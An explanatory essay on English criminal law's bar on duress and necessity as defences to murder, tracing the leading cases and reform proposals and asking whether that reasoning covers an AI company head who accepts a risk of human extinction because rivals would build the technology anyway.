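# Duress and necessity as defences to killing, and whether the legal bar on them covers extinction risk

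## What do duress, necessity and murder mean in law?

Duress and necessity are criminal defences in which the defendant usually admits the act but says that threats or circumstances forced it. In England, and in many countries that took their criminal law from England, duress is no defence to murder or attempted murder, and necessity is no defence to murder. This rule ("the bar") rests mainly on *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which shipwrecked sailors killed a cabin boy for food, and *R v Howe* (1987), in which men killed because another man threatened them.

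No court has had to decide the following case. The head of a company that builds artificial intelligence believes that the work has some chance, say one in twenty, of killing every human being, which writers on the subject call an extinction risk. The company carries on, and its head explains that rivals will build the same thing anyway and that stopping would only give the lead to people who take less care. The heads of some real companies have said similar things.

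The head of the company doesn't want anyone to die and isn't acting under a threat of death. Still, "we had no choice" sounds like duress, and "the alternative was worse" sounds like necessity. We need to know what the legal terms mean before we can decide whether the bar, or the reasoning behind it, should rule out such an answer.

### Three pleas

Duress by threats is the familiar kind of duress. For example, a robber tells a bank clerk that his partner is holding her son in a car outside and will shoot him unless she opens the vault. If she opens it, she has helped to steal, but she has a defence of duress.

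Duress of circumstances is the same defence, but the danger comes from the situation and nobody orders the crime. *Homicide law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a driver at a traffic light who sees someone coming with a gun. The driver races off and is charged with dangerous driving. The gunman did not order the driver to drive dangerously, but the driver reasonably saw no other way to stay alive.

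Necessity is the claim that the crime was the lesser of two evils. A surgeon who cuts open an unconscious stranger after a road crash does something that would ordinarily be a serious assault, but she does it because she judges the wound a lesser harm than the stranger's death. She makes that choice without being threatened or losing her nerve.

English judges have not kept duress of circumstances and necessity apart. *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its own lawyers, treats them under one heading and cites a Lord Chief Justice who thought the courts were right to blur the difference. It also gives the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen's definition of necessity, which the Court of Appeal approved in a case about separating conjoined twins. Stephen set three conditions. The defendant must have acted only to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, to himself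 or to people he was bound to protect, that he could not otherwise have avoided; he must have done no more than was reasonably necessary; and the evil he did must not have been out of proportion to the evil he avoided. Necessity is worth keeping separate because the last condition weighs one harm against another, which is not mainly what either form of duress is about.

### What a defendant needs for duress

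Both forms of duress have the same strict conditions. The defendant must reasonably believe that death or serious injury threatens them, their close family or someone for whom they reasonably feel responsible. The harm must be due at once or almost at once, with no safe way to avoid it, such as going to the police. The defendant must have acted as a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing their relevant characteristics, would have done. They must not have exposed themselves to the danger voluntarily, for instance by joining a gang. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

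The House of Lords' decision in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), then the country's highest court, shows most clearly how these fit together. Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said her boyfriend, who had a reputation for violence and drug dealing, told him his family would be hurt unless he burgled a house, and sent a man with him who said he had a gun. The trial judge gave the jury four questions. Did threats that Hasan genuinely believed drive him to do it? Would a reasonable person of his age and background have given way? Could he have avoided the burglary without harm to his family? Had he put himself in a position where he knew threats were likely? The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to nine years.

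The Lords then set stricter tests than the trial judge had. A defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine. A defendant who mixes with criminals loses the defence if he ought to have foreseen threats of violence, even if he did not.

Two other failed pleas in the CPS guidance show how narrow the defence of duress is, since heavy pressure alone is not enough. In *R v Cole* (1994) a loan shark threatened a borrower and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, and the borrower robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused the defence because the lender had demanded repayment but had not told him to rob anyone. In *R v Batchelor* (2013) the plea failed because the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years.

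### Justification and excuse

Lawyers and philosophers divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justification makes the act right, or at least permissible. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but the person who did it is not to blame. A surgeon who cuts into a patient to treat him has a justification. A man who breaks a stranger's arm because a gangster will otherwise break both his knees has, at best, an excuse. It was wrong to pass his misfortune on to the stranger, but most of us would have done the same.

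The bank clerk could claim either, since giving up money to save a child's life seems a good exchange. But according to the CPS guidance, English courts considering duress ask whether a reasonable person would have acted as she did, not whether she was right.

A successful plea of either kind ends in an acquittal, but the distinction affects the victim's right to resist. As the Law Commission sets out, self-defence is available only against an unjustified threat, so the stranger may hit back at the man who has come to break his arm, however desperate the man's situation. He would have a much weaker claim to resist someone whose act was justified.

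The distinction between justification and excuse also affects other people. If an act is justified, others in the same position may do it too, and bystanders may help. An excuse covers only the person who gave in to the pressure. In English law, for example, a helper whom nobody threatened can be guilty of an offence even if the person who carried it out is acquitted because of duress.

So the head of the AI company could be claiming either a justification or an excuse. If competition justifies running the risk, it justifies every rival in the same position, and the people exposed to the danger have little to complain about. If competition only excuses the company, the company has still wronged those people, and a government has good reason to stop the next company from taking the same risk.

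### Murder and the meaning of intention

The bar applies to murder, which in English law means unlawfully killing someone while intending to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm (really serious harm). The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences*, a consultation summary from June 2026, describes an attacker who means to injure someone seriously and stabs them in the hand. If the victim dies, that is murder, even though the attacker never meant to kill. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, not just to cause serious harm, and an act that goes beyond mere preparation.

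Intention usually just means aim, so a person can intend a result however unlikely it is. Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for students using a criminal law textbook, discusses Peter, who kills Olive by a method he thought unlikely to work. Because he acted in order to kill her, he intended her death.

The probability of death matters to the question of intention when the defendant was not aiming to kill. An example is someone who pushes a man off a high cliff for some other purpose, knowing that the fall will kill him. English law's present test for whether such a person intended the death comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son against something hard, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious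 injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention, and so convict of murder, if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him.

The Lords held that the judge had set the test too low. In such a case a jury may find intention only if it is sure that death or really serious harm was virtually certain to follow from what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant knew this. Even then the jury *may* find intention but does not have to, and critics have complained about this looseness ever since. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, thought that the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, "and hence between murder and manslaughter". The Lords quashed the murder conviction and replaced it with one for manslaughter.

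The law used to draw the line lower. In the 1970s, in *R v Hyam*, the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had set fire to a rival's house and killed the rival's children. The trial judge had told the jury that knowing death or serious injury to be "highly probable" was enough, and one of the judges in the majority would have accepted awareness of a serious risk. By 1998 the Lords had moved far from that position. Lord Steyn acknowledged that a murder charge might fail against a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because the terrorist probably did not foresee that death as a virtual certainty. He accepted this result because a manslaughter conviction was available and could still bring a life sentence.

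### Manslaughter and endangerment

Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, whereas life is only the maximum for manslaughter, which covers very different kinds of killing. Voluntary manslaughter is a killing that would be murder but for a partial defence: loss of control, diminished responsibility or a suicide pact. Involuntary manslaughter covers the other kinds, which require no intention to kill or do serious harm.

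- **Unlawful dangerous act manslaughter** is causing death by a crime that any reasonable person would have seen was bound to put someone at risk of some physical harm.
- **Gross negligence manslaughter** is causing death by breaching a duty of care when there was a serious and obvious risk of death. The breach must have been "truly exceptionally bad". The defendant need not have noticed the risk.
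- **Reckless manslaughter** is causing death by taking a known risk of death or serious injury. Prosecutors rarely charge it, and some academics doubt that it exists as a separate category.

A company can also commit corporate manslaughter, a statutory offence that applies to organisations and never to individuals.

Under the Law Commission's definition for a reformed offence, a defendant is reckless only if they were aware of the risk and taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances as they knew or believed them to be. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient knows that she may kill him, but she is not reckless because the risk is reasonable in the circumstances.

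These categories may change. The Law Commission proposes to divide murder into two degrees, limit the mandatory life sentence to those who intended to kill, and give reckless manslaughter a clear legal basis. Its consultation on the offences closed on 30 September 2026. A paper on the defences, including duress, should follow in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028, according to the Commission's project page, *Law of homicide* (2026).

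Every offence described so far, except attempted murder, requires a death. An endangerment offence consists of exposing others to danger, and is complete even if nobody is hurt. English law has no general endangerment offence, only specific ones. These include dangerous driving, the best known, and damaging property while reckless about whether that will endanger life. Endangerment offences matter for extinction risk because no court would be left to try a homicide charge after everyone had died.

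A driver is approaching a narrow bridge at speed, and a man is walking across it. Four states of mind she might have illustrate the legal distinctions.

| The driver | If the man dies | If he jumps clear |
|---|---|---|
| She steers at him, meaning to kill him | Murder | Attempted murder |
| She only wants to get across, but he fills the gap and she knows that hitting him is virtually certain to kill him | Murder, if the jury finds intention | Attempted murder, if the jury finds an intention to kill |
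| She thinks she can squeeze past, knows she might kill him, and unreasonably takes the chance | Reckless manslaughter in principle; causing death by dangerous driving is another possible charge | Dangerous driving |
| She is reading her phone and never notices him | Gross negligence manslaughter if her conduct was exceptionally bad; otherwise causing death by dangerous or careless driving | Dangerous or careless driving |

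The real case of *DPP v Smith*, decided around 1960, falls near the middle of this table. Smith, trying to avoid arrest, drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The House of Lords held that this was murder, partly because a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, whatever Smith himself had in mind. Parliament reversed the effect of that ruling in 1967. A jury today would have to decide what Smith actually intended or knew to be virtually certain.

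The head of the AI company most resembles the driver who tries to squeeze past. That driver's reasons matter even before any defence is considered, because they help determine whether she was reckless. If she is taking a dying passenger to hospital and the chance of hitting the man is tiny, a jury might decide that the risk was reasonable and that she was therefore not reckless.

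## What did the courts decide, and for what reasons?

The bar predates the leading cases. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, thought that a man whose attacker would kill him unless he killed an innocent bystander could lawfully kill the attacker but not the bystander, because "he ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". William Blackstone repeated this almost word for word in 1769. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), in a consultation paper on duress and necessity, notes that some commentators have found little authority for either writer's view. When English judges had to decide in 1884 whether necessity could excuse murder, they found no earlier decision they were willing to follow.

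### The killing of Richard Parker

Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens were sailing an English yacht, the *Mignonette*, when a storm wrecked it on the high seas. They escaped in an open boat with a third man, the ship's boy, Richard Parker, and very little food or water. The law professor J. C. Smith (1989) gives the jury's account of what followed in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*. After eighteen days, the only appreciable chance of saving anyone was to kill one person for the others to eat. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, all three men fed on his body, and a ship rescued them four days later. When they landed at Falmouth that September, they openly described what they had done.

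The Crown charged Dudley and Stephens with murder, and a jury at Exeter heard the case in November 1884. The judge had the jury return a special verdict, which sets out findings of fact and leaves other judges to decide what crime, if any, they amount to. The jurors found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker, who was much weaker and unable to resist, was likely to have died before them. The jurors said they did not know whether the killing was murder.

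Five High Court judges decided *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* in December. Their judgment, delivered by Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, describes the defence as "dangerous, immoral, and opposed to all legal principle". The judges had found it so strange that they stopped the Attorney General partway through his argument for the Crown to hear the other side's argument.

The defence lawyers' best authority was Francis Bacon, who thought that a man in the water after a boat sinks could justifiably push another man off a plank to save himself. Lord Coleridge replied that Bacon had cited nobody for this view, and that other writers had copied it without endorsing it. He accepted that Bacon might be right in some circumstances. But if Bacon meant that a man may save his own life by killing an innocent and unoffending neighbour, Coleridge said, that "certainly is not law at the present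 day".

Lord Coleridge preferred Hale, who had also held that a starving man who steals food is guilty of theft. Lord Coleridge reasoned that if Hale did not let hunger justify stealing, he would hardly have let it justify murder. James Fitzjames Stephen, who was still alive, was a more awkward authority. Lord Coleridge conceded that some of Stephen's language was perhaps wide enough to cover the killing of Parker. He added that he had the best authority for saying that Stephen had not meant it to, and that the court would have disagreed with Stephen if he had. More than a century later, the Court of Appeal approved Stephen's definition of necessity in the case of the conjoined twins.

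Lord Coleridge also noted that the men had killed Parker "upon the chance of preserving their own lives" and "with the certainty of depriving him of any possible chance of survival". He reasoned that the killing would have achieved nothing if a ship had found them the next day anyway, or if no ship had ever come. Smith objects that we should judge necessity by how things looked to the people in the boat, and that the jury had found no appreciable chance of survival without a killing. The Law Lords who considered the case a century later agreed that the sailors' necessity had been real.

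Smith's objection seems right, but the difference between chance and certainty still matters. Dudley and Stephens caused a certain death for an uncertain benefit, whereas the head of the AI company risks causing deaths. Lord Coleridge did not have to consider anyone who had only risked another person's life. He also excluded killing in war, confining himself to "private homicide".

The judges sentenced both men to death. The Crown then commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

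### From Lynch to Gotts

Nobody had threatened Dudley or Stephens, so their case did not settle how the law should treat someone who kills because of another person's threats. Judges settled that question in four decisions between 1975 and 1992, and changed their position during that time. The table shows who could plead duress by threats after each decision.

| After | The killer | Someone who helped the killer | Someone who tried to kill and failed |
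|---|---|---|---|
| *Lynch* (1975) | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled |
| *Abbott* (1976) | No | Yes | Unsettled |
| *Howe* (1987) | No | No | Unsettled |
| *Gotts* (1992) | No | No | No |

The first was the House of Lords' decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). Members of the IRA made Lynch drive them to a place where they shot a policeman, and then drive them away. He said he was certain they would have killed him if he refused. The trial judge would not let the jury consider duress, but the Lords held by three to two that he should have. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that a helper may be less to blame than the killer, so a helper might have a defence even if a killer had none. Lynch got a new trial, and the jury heard his defence and rejected it.

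The next year, in *Abbott v The Queen* (1976), a man who had taken part in the killing itself tried to use the same defence. The prosecution alleged that Abbott had held a woman while someone else stabbed her, and had then helped to bury her alive. His appeal went to the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. By three to two, it accepted *Lynch* but refused to extend it to someone who had carried out a killing. Lord Wilberforce, this time in the minority, saw no reason why denying the defence to every such killer made for "sounder law and better ethics".

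The resulting distinction often made little moral sense, as the facts of *R v Howe & Bannister* soon showed. Murray, aged 35, drove three younger men, Howe, Bannister and Bailey, to a public lavatory with a seventeen-year-old named Elgar, who was naked and sobbing. Howe and Bannister kicked and punched Elgar after Murray warned them that they would get similar treatment if they disobeyed, and then Bailey strangled him. The following night, Murray ordered Howe and Bannister to strangle a nineteen-year-old named Pollitt there, and they did. A third intended victim escaped.

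*Duress and the Criminal Law* (1988), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, reports that the judge at Howe and Bannister's trial allowed duress as a defence to Elgar's murder but not to Pollitt's, because they had only helped to kill Elgar but had strangled Pollitt themselves.

In *R v Howe* (1987), all five judges in the House of Lords overruled *Lynch* and took the defence away from helpers. They could instead have removed the inconsistency by giving killers the defence. Lord Griffiths could find no fair way to distinguish between the people involved in a murder. Lord Hailsham saw some merit in treating a person who did the irrevocable act differently from one who only helped to prepare for it, but he voted with the others. The Lords also refused to let duress reduce murder to manslaughter.

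Lord Brandon agreed with the outcome, but thought it illogical, and probably unjust, that duress should be a complete defence to every lesser crime and not even a partial defence to murder. He agreed because he saw no valid distinction between those who kill and those who help them, because the common law had developed this way over several centuries, and because he thought any change should come from Parliament. Lord Bridge doubted that the defence of duress had any coherent principle behind it, and thought the law might have developed more logically if judges had used duress only to reduce the sentence.

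The House of Lords extended the bar to attempted murder in *R v Gotts* (1992), by a majority of three to two. Gotts, a teenager, said his father had threatened to shoot him unless he killed his mother. He tried to kill her and wounded her. When the trial judge ruled that duress was no defence, Gotts pleaded guilty, and the judge put him on probation for three years.

Lord Jauncey, for the majority, compared two stabbings. One man stabs his victim meaning to kill, but surgeons save the victim's life. Another inflicts almost the same wound meaning only to injure, and his victim dies because help comes too late. The second man is a murderer and cannot plead duress. Lord Jauncey saw no logic in allowing the first man to plead it, since he had meant to do something worse and had failed by "pure chance".

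Lord Keith, dissenting, doubted that someone acting under duress has the more evil intention. He imagined a man who drives a load of explosives into a checkpoint to kill the guards because his wife and children are under threat. If the plan fails, the driver will probably be as relieved as anyone. Lord Keith thought murder was in a class of its own because the victim had died.

Because Lord Jauncey's view prevailed, the bar can apply even when nobody dies. It applies only if the defendant intended to kill, or intended serious harm and caused death. A man who shoots someone in the leg under threat, intending serious harm but not death, can therefore plead duress unless the victim dies. Lord Griffiths had admitted in *Howe* that this was an anomaly and attributed it to the law's special regard for human life.

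In a remark that did not affect the result, Lord Jauncey said that when the early writers discussed duress, an offence against the person was likely to have only one or two victims, and criminals could not easily get weapons capable of mass injury. He suggested that Parliament might consider removing the defence for all very serious crimes. He was thinking of terrorists, not companies, but the scale of the possible harm was part of his reason for wanting a wider bar.

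The bar has not changed since *Gotts*. In the Privy Council's *Caryn Moss v The King* (2023), a woman from the Bahamas had driven a protected witness to a dead end, where gunmen shot him. She said one of the plotters had threatened her. The judges restated that duress is no defence to murder or attempted murder, but left open whether it can be a defence to conspiracy to murder. They quoted Lord Bingham, who had set out the same bar in *Hasan* while calling the logic of the argument for abolishing it "irresistible".

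### Why the two bars stand together

In *Howe* the Lords relied heavily on *Dudley and Stephens*, although the danger in *Howe* came from a violent man rather than a shipwreck. Lord Hailsham regarded duress as simply the kind of necessity that wrongful threats produce. He called the difference between a threat from a person and any other danger "a distinction without a relevant difference", because he could not see how a person of ordinary courage could be excused for giving way to one and not the other.

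Lord Mackay set out the argument most clearly. Duress would be allowed as a defence to murder because the defendant had no other way to save himself, or someone such as his own child. Dudley and Stephens had been in essentially that position, and the court had refused to excuse them. If that refusal was right, it was also right to refuse the defence to Howe and Bannister. Lord Hailsham accepted that allowing their appeals would have meant declaring *Dudley and Stephens* bad law, and he would not do that.

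This argument makes each bar depend on the other, so anyone who thinks the court was wrong about the sailors has less reason to accept *Howe*. It also works better for excuses than for justifications. If the question is how much fear a person can withstand, a gunman's threat and starvation at sea may well be equivalent. But a surgeon who cuts open an unconscious stranger claims that she did the right thing, and a rule about giving way to pressure does not address that claim. In *Lynch*, Lord Simon cited a book by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams for the view that duress is a kind of necessity, but Williams later decided that the two defences rest on different foundations.

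To refuse a plea like the surgeon's in a murder case, the judges needed reasons that applied to justifications as well as excuses. They gave five main reasons for the bar, but some apply only to excuses.

### 1. Nobody can measure one life against another

Lord Coleridge asked by what standard anyone could compare the value of lives: "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" The men in the boat had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting", and he saw no more necessity to kill Parker than one of the grown men. Lord Hailsham thought that a reasonable man under threat might reflect that an innocent stranger's life was worth at least as much as his own. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should give anyone the right to choose which innocent person should die.

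Glanville Williams thought the only satisfying reason in *Dudley and Stephens* was the problem of choosing a victim. That reason assumes that the killer must choose between people with an equal claim to live, as the sailors did. It has less force where circumstances have already determined who must die if the others are to live.

The argument also assumes that one life is being exchanged for another, but Smith points out that this is often untrue of murder, because an intention to do serious harm is enough. If a gang tells a man to shoot someone in the kneecaps or die, and the victim bleeds to death, the man can be guilty of murder. Most victims of kneecapping survive, so he was weighing his life against a terrible injury, and a reasonable person might well think the injury the lesser evil.

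### 2. The person who profits would be the judge

Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He reasoned that if necessity could justify killing, the man who stood to gain from a death would also decide whether it was necessary. He feared that the principle could become a legal cover for "unbridled passion and atrocious crime", though he did not call Dudley and Stephens devilish.

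Taken literally, this worry applies to every defence based on an emergency. A man who kills in self-defence also decides for himself that he has to, and benefits from doing so. A jury protects the victim's interests by later asking whether the man's belief and response were reasonable, and it could ask the same about a killing from necessity.

But a jury comes too late to help the dead person, so the argument is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and the decision-maker has a lot to gain. Because it does not depend on a threat, or even on an intention to kill, it also applies easily to the head of the AI company, who would be deciding both how dangerous the work is and whether competition makes it necessary. That person would stand to make a great deal of money from one of the answers. With extinction risk, a jury might never review the decision.

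### 3. The law may demand heroism

Lord Coleridge denied that people always have a right, let alone a duty, to preserve their own lives. A ship's captain may have to die for the crew, the crew for the passengers, and soldiers for women and children. He admitted that "we are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," but said that a judge who might have given way to temptation still has no right to call it an excuse.

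Those examples depend on the defendant owing the victim a special duty. Captains and soldiers accept such duties when they take the job. Dudley had been the captain of the *Mignonette*, so he arguably owed Parker such a duty, but Howe and Bannister had no comparable duty to Elgar or Pollitt.

Lord Hailsham had often known people "of no more than ordinary fortitude" to behave heroically, and he did not think a law could be just or humane if it protected "the coward and poltroon" at an innocent victim's expense. Smith replies that nobody wanted to protect cowards, since the defence would have been available only where a person of reasonable courage would also have given way. Smith also argues that heroes get medals because they have done more than their duty, and that nobody should get a life sentence for falling short of heroism.

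Lord Hailsham's argument also assumes that the life a hero gives up is his own. In duress cases the threat is often against a child, and a mother whose children die after she refuses to help a gunman has not obviously acted heroically. When *Lynch* was still before the Northern Ireland courts, Lord Lowry observed that a threat to the defendant's family introduces a new and different moral factor. Herbert Wechsler and Jerome Michael had made a similar point in 1937, writing that once a third person's life is at stake, "even the path of heroism is obscure", and *Murder under duress and judicial decision-making in the House of Lords* (Walters, 1988) quotes this passage against Lord Hailsham.

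### 4. The defence would help terrorists and gangs

Stephen had made the basic argument in 1883. Criminal law is itself a system of threats, and it would be strange to withdraw the threat of hanging as soon as somebody else threatens to shoot. Worse, a gang leader could give his followers immunity by threatening to kill them if they disobeyed. Lord Simon, dissenting in *Lynch*, feared that a defence of duress to murder would be a charter for terrorists. His view had prevailed by the time of *Howe*, where Lord Griffiths spoke of "a rising tide of violence and terrorism" against which the law had to stand firm.

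The bar can discourage such killings only if a person with a gun to his head knows the rule and cares more about a future murder trial than about dying now, which is hard to believe of most people. But the judges also worried about false claims of duress. The prosecution has to disprove the defence, which can be very difficult when the only witnesses belong to the same gang.

Other rules already deal with much of this danger. In the same year as *Howe*, the Court of Appeal began to deny duress to people who had voluntarily joined violent gangs, and *Hasan* later made that rule stricter. Juries are also less gullible than some judges feared. Lynch's jury heard his story about the IRA and still convicted him.

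This reason also has no obvious bearing on shipwrecks. No one recruited or threatened the sailors to get Parker killed, and refusing to excuse them will not make shipwrecks less likely. The reason supports the bar on duress by threats but gives very little support to the bar on necessity, even though the Lords tied the two together.

### 5. Mercy belongs to the executive

Lord Coleridge thought that judges should declare the law even when it seemed too severe in a particular case, and leave the Sovereign to show mercy, as happened in the sailors' case. A century later, Lord Hailsham and Lord Griffiths expected officials to show similar mercy. The Home Secretary and the Parole Board could release a deserving murderer early, and prosecutors could decide not to charge one. When counsel put some hard cases to Lord Griffiths, he thought it "inconceivable" that anyone would prosecute such people,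 who would be the main witnesses against whoever had threatened them.

This reason depends on officials being merciful, and on a murder conviction doing no great injustice if the punishment is light. Smith rejects both assumptions. A person who did nothing wrong should not have to depend on a prosecutor's kindness, and even a convicted murderer who is released early remains on licence for life and can be recalled to prison. Gotts could be given probation only because his mother survived and attempted murder, unlike murder, carries no mandatory sentence.

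Still, these judges' reliance on mercy shows that they did not think everyone to whom the bar applies deserves severe punishment. They thought the courts should call such killings murder whatever happened to the killer afterwards. The bar could therefore be right as a public statement of what nobody may do and still be a poor guide to how much blame a particular person deserves.

### Killing one to save several

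In *Howe*, Lord Hailsham considered a defendant who must choose between suffering death or serious injury and deliberately taking an innocent life. Because the victim's life is at least as valuable as the defendant's own, he said, "a man cannot claim he is choosing the lesser of two evils". Instead, the man is adopting the "morally disreputable principle that the end justifies the means".

There are two arguments here. The first is that saving one life does not outweigh taking another. The second is that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong even as a means to a good result. Both arguments rule out killing one person to save one other, but only the second rules out killing one person to save several.

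Smith tests them on the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge. An army corporal and, apparently, dozens of others were in the water near a rope ladder. A young man on the ladder was frozen by cold or fear, and nobody could get past him. The corporal shouted at him for ten minutes, then told someone closer to push him off. The young man fell into the water, and as far as anyone knows nobody saw him again. The corporal and others climbed to safety.

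If every life counts equally, the corporal chose by far the lesser evil, so Lord Hailsham's comparison gives no grounds for condemning him. Only the second argument does, and it would apply just as much if a hundred people had been in the water. Philosophers call such a rule an absolute prohibition, because no benefit, however large, can outweigh it.

Comparing the lives lost and saved could not have condemned Dudley and Stephens either, since they killed one person to save three. To use invented numbers, if eating Parker raised each of the three men's chances of survival from one in ten to six in ten, it saved one and a half lives on average and lost at most one. So when Lord Hailsham reaffirmed the decision against the sailors, he was either treating the deliberate killing of an innocent person as absolutely prohibited or relying on some of the other reasons for the bar.

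Mr Justice Grove, one of the five judges in 1884, wrote a note that reached Lord Coleridge too late for the judgment. He argued that if the first killing was justified and no rescue had come, two of the survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and then the stronger of those two in killing the weaker. Three people might be "justifiably killed to give the fourth a chance of surviving". Grove meant this as an objection, but a person who only counts lives could accept it, because one survivor is better than none. The example is disturbing because each man would be looking round the boat for the next victim, so the problem lies in how victims are chosen and who chooses them.

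Neither problem is as serious in the ferry case. The corporal did not select the man on the ladder, who was already there and, through no fault of his own, blocking the only way out. Smith uses both facts to argue that a court could distinguish *Dudley and Stephens* and should acquit. The coroner at the Zeebrugge inquest seems to have taken a similar view. He told the jury that a reasonable act of self-preservation, or one that preserves other lives, "is not necessarily murder at all". No court tested that view, because nobody prosecuted the corporal. The strict rule in *Howe* contains no exception for him, though the Court of Appeal later allowed one for the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins.

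Ireland's Law Reform Commission concludes more generally that if a killer who saves more lives than he takes has done the right thing, he should have a complete defence because he chose the lesser evil, not because he was too frightened to resist. Anyone who thinks he should still be guilty has to explain what is wrong with the killing other than its result.

Smith's last example, which builds on one the Lords discussed in *Howe*, involves a risk of death. A gunman hijacks a woman's car with her two children inside and tells her to drive him to a barracks and stop opposite the sentry. She realises that he means to shoot the sentry. When she hesitates, he threatens to kill the children. The plan could still fail in many ways, so she must choose between her children's lives and a *risk* to the sentry's. Smith thinks this makes her act justified and not merely excusable. But if the gunman succeeds,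 she has knowingly helped him commit murder, and *Howe* leaves her without a defence, however likely the sentry had seemed to survive when she agreed to drive.

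## Which legal systems allow the defences, and why?

The Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) describes a gunman who takes over a taxi, points his weapon at the driver's head and names a destination, adding that he might shoot somebody when they arrive. The driver obeys, and the gunman kills a person there. Under the bar on duress as a defence to murder, a jury can convict the driver of murder, and the judge must then give him a life sentence, like the gunman. The Commission thought this wrong because the driver may deserve little or no blame, and it proposed a defence for drivers in similar positions.

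Many other countries let a defendant charged with killing plead duress. They disagree about whether the defence excuses the defendant or justifies the killing, and about how much harm a person may do and still have a defence.

### The English proposal

The Law Commission recommended making duress a full defence to murder and attempted murder. It argued that the law should not brand someone a murderer if an ordinary person of reasonable courage might have acted the same way.

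It also compared duress with the partial defences. A man who kills because someone provoked him or he has a mental disorder may be guilty only of manslaughter, although he did not kill to save anyone. A man who kills under duress does so to avoid death or serious injury, which gives him a better moral claim. *The Paradox of Disallowing Duress as a Defence to Murder* draws the same contrast and traces the provocation defence to a seventeenth-century "concession to human frailty".

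The Commission had first proposed a compromise in which duress would only reduce first-degree murder to second-degree murder. Most of the people it consulted liked this, but it could find no principled way to apply the idea to other crimes. For example, duress could not reduce attempted murder to attempted manslaughter, because English law has no such offence. Ireland's Law Reform Commission was more sympathetic to a partial defence. It thought the case for one was coherent if the defence of duress rests on the defendant's constrained choice rather than on his having chosen the lesser evil.

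The full defence would have been narrow, covering only threats of death or life-threatening harm, whereas duress normally covers any threat of serious injury. The defendant would also have had to show that he had no realistic chance of going to the police and had not unjustifiably exposed himself to the threat. He would have had to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, although the prosecution must normally disprove duress. The Commission justified reversing the burden on the grounds that duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove, that murder is very serious, and that human rights law obliges the state to protect life.

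Andrew Ashworth, a professor of criminal law, accepted that this had some practical force but not that it was fair. If only the driver and the gunman know what happened in the taxi, the driver will find it as hard to prove his story as the prosecution would to disprove it. He thought nobody should face conviction "for failing to establish their innocence".

Two other academics objected to a complete acquittal. Dr Rogers argued that people who intend to kill have decided that one innocent person's life is worth more than another's, and that this decision "is not theirs to make". He preferred a conviction for second-degree murder, which would affirm the value of the victim's life and still let a judge keep the defendant out of prison. He also called the Commission's proposal "politically unthinkable". Professor Wilson wanted a separate offence for coerced killers, which would spare them the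 mandatory sentence and the label of murderer but still record their responsibility for an innocent person's death.

Rogers's argument is strongest against someone who shoots a stranger to save himself. It is weaker against the taxi driver, who has not picked a victim and may hope that nobody gets shot. Rogers was discussing people who intend death, and his argument would need some adjustment to apply to people who only put others at risk.

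The government decided in 2011 that the time was not right for such a large reform of homicide law. The Law Commission returned to duress in August 2025 with a call for evidence, in which it took no position and invited arguments on both sides. It has not yet published its proposals on the defences. The 2006 report left out necessity because it is a defence to many crimes besides homicide, and the Commission has not yet decided whether to include it this time. A reform confined to duress might help the taxi driver, but it would not settle whether anyone may kill when killing is the lesser evil.

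The bar produces some odd results. The Commission, citing a 2011 case, says duress is a defence to conspiracy to murder. So a man who helps plan a killing because of threats may have a defence to the conspiracy, but he has none if he goes on to attempt the murder. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (2007) summarises a case in which a 13-year-old boy said he had been too frightened to disobey his father. The Court of Appeal acknowledged there might be grounds for criticising a law that gave such a child no defence to murder, but applied the bar anyway.

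The bar's long history is open to question. *The Historical Development of Duress and the Unfounded Result of Denying Duress* (2022) argues that English law first recognised duress as an excuse for treason, and that duress therefore excused unlawful killing from the beginning.

### Forgiving the act or approving of it

Much of this disagreement comes from treating duress as a single kind of defence. In *Killing Under Duress*, a philosopher's response to *Howe*, Uniacke (1989) argues that the judges' view of duress was too simple. Some acts under duress are morally justified, and for these the defence works like necessity. Others are wrong but excusable. Only some of the excuses rest on the claim that the person was not fully responsible, much as provocation does.

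Three people threatened by a gunman could illustrate this. One drives the gunman across town because he will otherwise kill her children, and she correctly thinks he is unlikely to hurt anyone else. She may be doing the right thing. Another is so terrified that he hardly knows what he is doing when he pulls the trigger, so he is not fully in control of himself. A third calmly decides to shoot a stranger rather than die. He is in control and does wrong, but we might hesitate to punish him if we suspect that we would have done the same.

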